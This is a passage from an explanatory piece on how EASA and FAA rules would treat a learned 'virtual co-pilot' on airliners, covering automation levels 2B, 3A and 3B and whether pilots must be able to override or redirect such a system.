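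EASA's example of a Level 2B system, the virtual co-pilot, is the obvious candidate. It could cross-check the pilot's entries and perhaps notice that the pilot had stopped responding. But Level 2 assumes that a human can oversee and override the system. If the only pilot at the controls collapses, nobody can do that until the other pilot is awake, seated and aware of the situation. For those minutes, the virtual co-pilot would need the authority of a Level 3 system and would have to be reliable enough to use it. A manufacturer therefore could not get such a system approved by promising that a human can always step in.

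### Must a human be able to redirect it?

EASA and the FAA would both require a learned system on an airliner with pilots to be shown safe beforehand and to let the pilots intervene. For Level 2 systems, EASA asks for evidence of safety and for a human who can override the system at any time. The FAA's roadmap concentrates on the evidence, but the agency's rule 25.1302 already requires that pilots be able to intervene in a way that suits the task. EASA goes further toward directability by also asking that pilots be able to correct the system's picture of the situation and reassign its tasks.

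What regulators ask of a learned system changes at Level 3. At Level 3A, a person can still override the system but may not be watching when it makes a mistake. At Level 3B, nobody can redirect it during the flight, so the safety case depends on what the manufacturer showed beforehand and on the aircraft's automatic protections. That may well be enough for a small drone over empty land. For an airliner, the manufacturer would have to show that the system can handle unforeseen failures, which were Billings's main reason for keeping a pilot.
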